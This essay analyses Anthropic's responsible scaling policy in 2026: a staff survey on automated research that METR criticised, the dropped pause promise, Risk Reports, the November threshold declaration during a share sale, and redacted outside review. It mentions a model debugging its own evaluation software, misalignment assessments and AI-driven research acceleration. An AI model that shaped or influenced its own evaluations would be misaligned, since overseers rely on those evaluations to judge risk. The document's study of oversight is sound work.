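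By August 2025 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had joined Anthropic in saying that their best models might help extremists, though not states, to make biological weapons. Three months earlier none of the four had said so. The simple prediction that companies will never find danger is therefore wrong, at least for biology. The companies now based their claims of safety on their safeguards, which they also assessed themselves. Stein-Perlman found decent evidence for the filters at Anthropic and OpenAI, and almost no information from DeepMind. xAI claimed that its security could keep out a motivated criminal, which he thought very implausible.

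### Sixteen members of staff

In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed AI R&D-4, the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work. Most of the company's automated tests were no longer useful because the model passed them. It scored 0.612 on a set of small research projects, and a score below 0.6 would have shown that it had not crossed the threshold. Another test required it to make a piece of machine-learning code run faster. Its best speed-up was 190-fold with Anthropic's standard software around it and 427-fold with an experimental set-up. Anthropic had estimated that a human expert would need about 40 hours to achieve a 300-fold speed-up. The model fell short on a few tasks, such as the harder parts of writing a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language.

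Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff. Anthropic asked them whether the model had a better than even chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given improvements to the tools and software around it. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Some of the last five had also given answers that seemed inconsistent with this, for instance that the model probably couldn't manage a week-long task even with help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It gave the final result as 0 out of 16.

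Staff also estimated that the model made them 30% to 700% more productive, with a median estimate of 100%. Anthropic had set no pass mark for the survey in advance. It called its case "more tenuous than for any previous model" and expected that models in the near future could well cross the threshold. It also disclosed that time pressure had led its staff to use Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that tested it, though it didn't think this had created a significant risk.

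Anthropic relied on the same survey in its first Risk Report, a periodic assessment of the overall danger from its models. In May 2026, METR published its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which included details of the questionnaire that Anthropic had not made public. The lowest estimate that staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at zero, so even a unanimous result could not show that the chance was very low. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%.

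The wording also favored reassuring answers. Staff were told at the start of the questionnaire that it was one of the main inputs in deciding whether the stricter ASL-4 rules applied. The main question was in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months. Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, and METR thought that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

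One of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no, and told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". In fact, 15 people thought the chance was below 50%, some only after the follow-up, and one had not answered. METR expected Anthropic to correct this in the Risk Report, so it issued a second version of its review without the complaint.

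METR wrote that if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's Risk Report, it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed with the conclusion because it also had its own test results, and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research.

The review is weaker evidence about motive. Careless survey design, unlike careless elicitation, can err in either direction, so it is some evidence of motive that the wording, the follow-ups and the miscount all favoured the reassuring answer. But people who sincerely and correctly believed that the model was far from replacing a researcher could have written the same questionnaire. Anthropic had also published the original figures of 11, 3 and 2 itself and given METR the questions. It kept a right to veto the review but did not use it.

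Anthropic also had little to lose from a different result. A yes from the staff would have been awkward publicity, but it would not have delayed the release. Opus 4.6 already had the security that AI R&D-4 required. Because Anthropic no longer wanted to depend on such a subjective judgement, it had also prepared the required written case about misaligned goals, which it later published.

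## Anthropic's change of policy in 2026 and what followed

If a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, AI R&D-5 or CBRN-4, Anthropic would have needed protections it did not have, and its leaders saw a reasonable chance of this happening within two years. People generally took the old policy to mean that the company would then have to stop state-backed hackers from stealing its models. Holden Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on the policy, thought it could do that so soon only by pausing AI development, potentially for years, or by putting security so far ahead of its other work that the effect would be much the same.

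Karnofsky led the writing of version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, and published a personal account of it the same day. He wrote that declaring either threshold crossed could have been extremely damaging to the company and would have done the public little good. He had felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and similar pressure to declare that the safeguards were on track. He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments.

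Someone who had helped to launch these policies, and then worked inside one, had now confirmed the incentive that critics described in 2023. But he did not name any test that Anthropic had weakened or any result that it had interpreted too favorably. He also had some reason to stress the pressure, since it was one of his main arguments for a change he had been pushing for since February 2025. However, an employee gains little by telling the public that his company's risk assessments are under strain. His account also fits the activation of ASL-3, when Anthropic declared that the threshold might have been crossed and its safeguards were nearly ready, whereas the safeguards for higher thresholds were years away.

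Karnofsky doubted that a pause would have persuaded anyone else to slow down. He expected Anthropic's evidence to stay ambiguous for a long time, as its biology results had, and thought a company that paused in this "grey zone" would seem to be raising a false alarm.

### What replaced the pause

Of the three remedies proposed in 2023, Anthropic chose to make it less burdensome to declare that a model had crossed a capability threshold. It dropped the implied promise to pause and moved its most demanding safeguards, including protection against theft by state-level attackers, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry, which it said it could not commit to following alone. Anthropic itself promised to maintain the ASL-3 protections, publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap of safety goals that it does not treat as hard commitments, and issue a Risk Report every three to six months. It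 also said it would work towards having outsiders review these reports.

Karnofsky thought the reports would be more honest because their authors would no longer have to reach a particular conclusion to avoid a pause. The worked example from 2023 shows when that should help. Suppose a missed crossing still costs the company $100 million, but declaring one now costs only $20 million in bad publicity and extra paperwork. In millions of dollars, the company's gain from strong testing is:

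0.3 × 0.4 × (100 − 20) − 5 = +4.6

However, this assumes that a company avoids the $100 million by declaring the crossing. If it declares the crossing but carries on as before, the harm can still happen, and a declared crossing costs it $120 million. Strong testing then leaves it $7.4 million worse off. Cheaper declarations therefore improve the incentive only if the company does something useful with what it learns.

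In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams and Freund at first disliked the change but came round to it. They compared three things Anthropic could have done when it reached a threshold without the required safeguards. Pausing would have meant falling behind. Using its escape clause would have tempted it to argue that it was adding little to the existing danger even when it was adding a lot. The third option, which Anthropic chose, was to drop the promise and explain why. Williams and Freund preferred this, partly because they had never thought a pause likely.

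They still thought that dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have shown that the company took the danger seriously, and they doubted that a Risk Report that admitted high risk but justified release would cause the same alarm. They also objected that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, so for now it is "grading its own homework". They suggested firmer commitments that would have placed relatively little burden on the company, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals.

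Others objected to the loss of the promise itself. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, included the new policy in a list of complaints about Anthropic because it dropped commitments to slow down or stop. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the change was necessary for flexibility. He also listed things Anthropic had done to its own disadvantage, including aggressively filtering biology questions and delaying its Mythos model. If a company will delay a model without having promised to, its test results can still matter. But outsiders can't predict when it will do so, and the old policy was meant to make that predictable.

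Karnofsky accepted this limitation. He didn't think such a policy should try to make a company safe even if nobody there cared about safety, roughly the standard Stein-Perlman had quoted in 2024. He expected the policies to work mainly through employees who took them seriously and outsiders who compared one company's reports with another's.

### The threshold for automated research

In version 3.0 of its responsible scaling policy, Anthropic dropped the AI R&D-4 threshold and the written case about misaligned goals that the threshold had required. It kept the old measure for AI R&D-5, two years of AI progress in one year, as its only research threshold.

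Anthropic then changed the definition in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from 8 July, which gives two ways to meet the threshold. The first is for models to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" progress at double the fastest rate it had sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to the research. The second also requires that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling and that the trend seem likely to lead to further acceleration.

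Doubling the rate of progress takes much more than doubling researchers' productivity. In the policy's example, computing power grows threefold in a year and methods improve threefold, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling that rate means an 81-fold gain in a year. If computing power still grows only threefold, methods have to improve 27-fold, which is three times their old rate, since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3. Ajeya Cotra (2026) added in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that researchers also need computing power for experiments. In a simple model where labour and computing matter equally, tripling the rate at which methods improve takes about nine times as much labour.

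The ninefold baseline is only an illustration. But if the company's own baseline is much lower than the 35-fold a year used for its old threshold, the July threshold is easier to reach than the old one.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered its models as of 15 July. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, but by less than a factor of 2. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic was less definite in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

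METR had access to the private version and calculated from its figures that one of Anthropic's indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not.

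The public wording was accurate and matched what Anthropic thought most likely, but it left out the doubt the company had expressed in private. By then no pause depended on the answer, so removing the pause had not been enough to make Anthropic share that doubt publicly. A company about to sell shares might have other reasons to prefer a reassuring sentence, and might also want to keep precise figures from its competitors.

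In other respects the reports were as candid as Karnofsky had hoped. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, wrote that he had been wrong to be sceptical of them. He had expected mistakes at least as bad as the ones Anthropic described in August, but hadn't expected the company to disclose them all.

### The declaration of 10 November

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time, and it filed several versions of its prospectus that autumn. Nicholas Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared what they contained about the threshold:

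| Date in 2026 | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|
| 26 October, first filing | It might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
| 2 November, first amendment | It had failed to identify one in time in the past, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November, system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | It did not consider this model, its newest release, to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain |
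| 10 November, second amendment | It had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and by what it expected from future models, not by what it had observed from current ones |

The last two positions are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's progress. Anthropic did not specify in the filing which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected from them.

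The declaration did not oblige Anthropic to stop anything. Under the July policy, Anthropic plans to respond to this threshold by carrying out ambitious security research, keeping and analysing logs of all critical AI development, testing its models' alignment systematically, improving its own attempts to break its safeguards, and reporting on this work, subject to outside review. It recommends much more for the industry as a whole, including that developers make a strong argument that even leading states could not use stolen models to cause a catastrophe. In the filing, Anthropic wrote that it was still evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold.

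Even the duty to get an outside review is uncertain. The policy requires one when a significantly redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the research threshold. On 9 November Anthropic concluded that its newest released model had not crossed the threshold, and the next day it concluded that the company had. On a literal reading, Anthropic could publish a significantly redacted report on its current models without having to get an outside review.

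Anthropic dropped the pause in February and declared the crossing in November. That order is consistent with Anthropic declaring the crossing because the consequences of doing so had become minor. But the consequences were just as minor in August, when one indicator already stood at 1.97, and Anthropic didn't declare it then.

Faster progress is one alternative explanation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on the same day as its review of the Risk Report. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in the assessment, wrote the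 next day that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) showed that published estimates of the speed-up had risen during the autumn from at least 1.5 to about 1.7 and then 1.9. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI.)

The measurements were too imprecise to settle the question, though. The 1.9 comes from an index that combines many benchmarks, and METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed them. Lorica (2026) pointed out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the figure fell to 1.4 when models from other companies were included. Progress had brought Anthropic close enough to the threshold that either answer was defensible.

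The definition mattered more directly, because Anthropic said it met the threshold on expected progress. A rule that counted only observed progress might have produced no declaration. Counting expected progress is sensible because benchmark scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it has happened. METR had asked for evidence that would give earlier warning in its review of the February Risk Report.

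But the end of the pause requirement may also have influenced the wording. In the discussion of Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic employee had argued against tying a pause to a forecast, because that would distort the forecasts. Once a crossing no longer required a pause, letting a forecast trigger the threshold had much milder consequences for Anthropic. If so, the milder consequences of declaring a crossing did contribute to the November declaration, by making a more sensitive threshold acceptable.

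The share sale also made it riskier for Anthropic to stay silent. US law makes companies liable to investors for misleading statements and important omissions in these filings. Anthropic planned to sell about 801 million shares at $70 to $78 each, raising $56 billion to $63 billion, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November. The liability works like the second remedy from 2023, a larger penalty for missing a danger, except that it protects investors. Zinner found no separate announcement of the crossing in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, which suggests that the disclosure rules strongly influenced when and where the public learned of it. METR's review, published five days before the filing, would also have made it awkward to say nothing.

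Faster progress, the definition and the filing rules would together be enough to explain the declaration, so it is weak evidence that Anthropic had been holding back such a declaration under the old policy. It also does not show that Anthropic would have made the same declaration if doing so had still required a pause.

### Outside reviewers

By the autumn, METR was checking much of Anthropic's reasoning, on terms that varied between reviews. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes after its comments.

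They expected the terms to change because Anthropic had announced a new arrangement on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators*. Six METR staff would have access much like employees' access. Anthropic could not veto their reports, though it could require narrow redactions.

METR's study of research acceleration, which ran from 12 August to 29 October, shows how much redaction can matter. Anthropic supplied internal training data, staff interviews and benchmark scores for unreleased models, but it could refuse individual requests. METR controlled its methods and conclusions. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published text, and METR could disclose that information had been removed and whether the findings depended on it.

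METR shared its main conclusions about risk freely but reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Brinsa quotes METR as saying that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

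Anthropic chooses the reviewers for the formal reviews in its policy, after consulting its board and with the approval of the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The reviewers must have relevant expertise and no financial interest in the company, and their income should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar firms. They receive the full Risk Report, except for anything Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons. They may publicly criticise the company and its redactions, but may not reveal confidential information such as a model's design, cost or size.

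The Trust's approval makes it harder for Anthropic to seek out a lenient reviewer, as critics had feared companies would. Karnofsky also raised the problem that Anthropic's employees have many friends in the AI safety community and could become major donors to the nonprofits best placed to review the company. The policy bars close personal relationships between individual reviewers and Anthropic's staff, but it doesn't mention donations. So far METR has disagreed with Anthropic in public, most clearly over whether the July models had crossed the threshold.

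Outsiders are less able to assess the November declaration. It rests on forecasts, and METR listed forecasts for future models among the evidence it could not describe because of Anthropic's redactions. METR's access for the study also ended twelve days before Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold.
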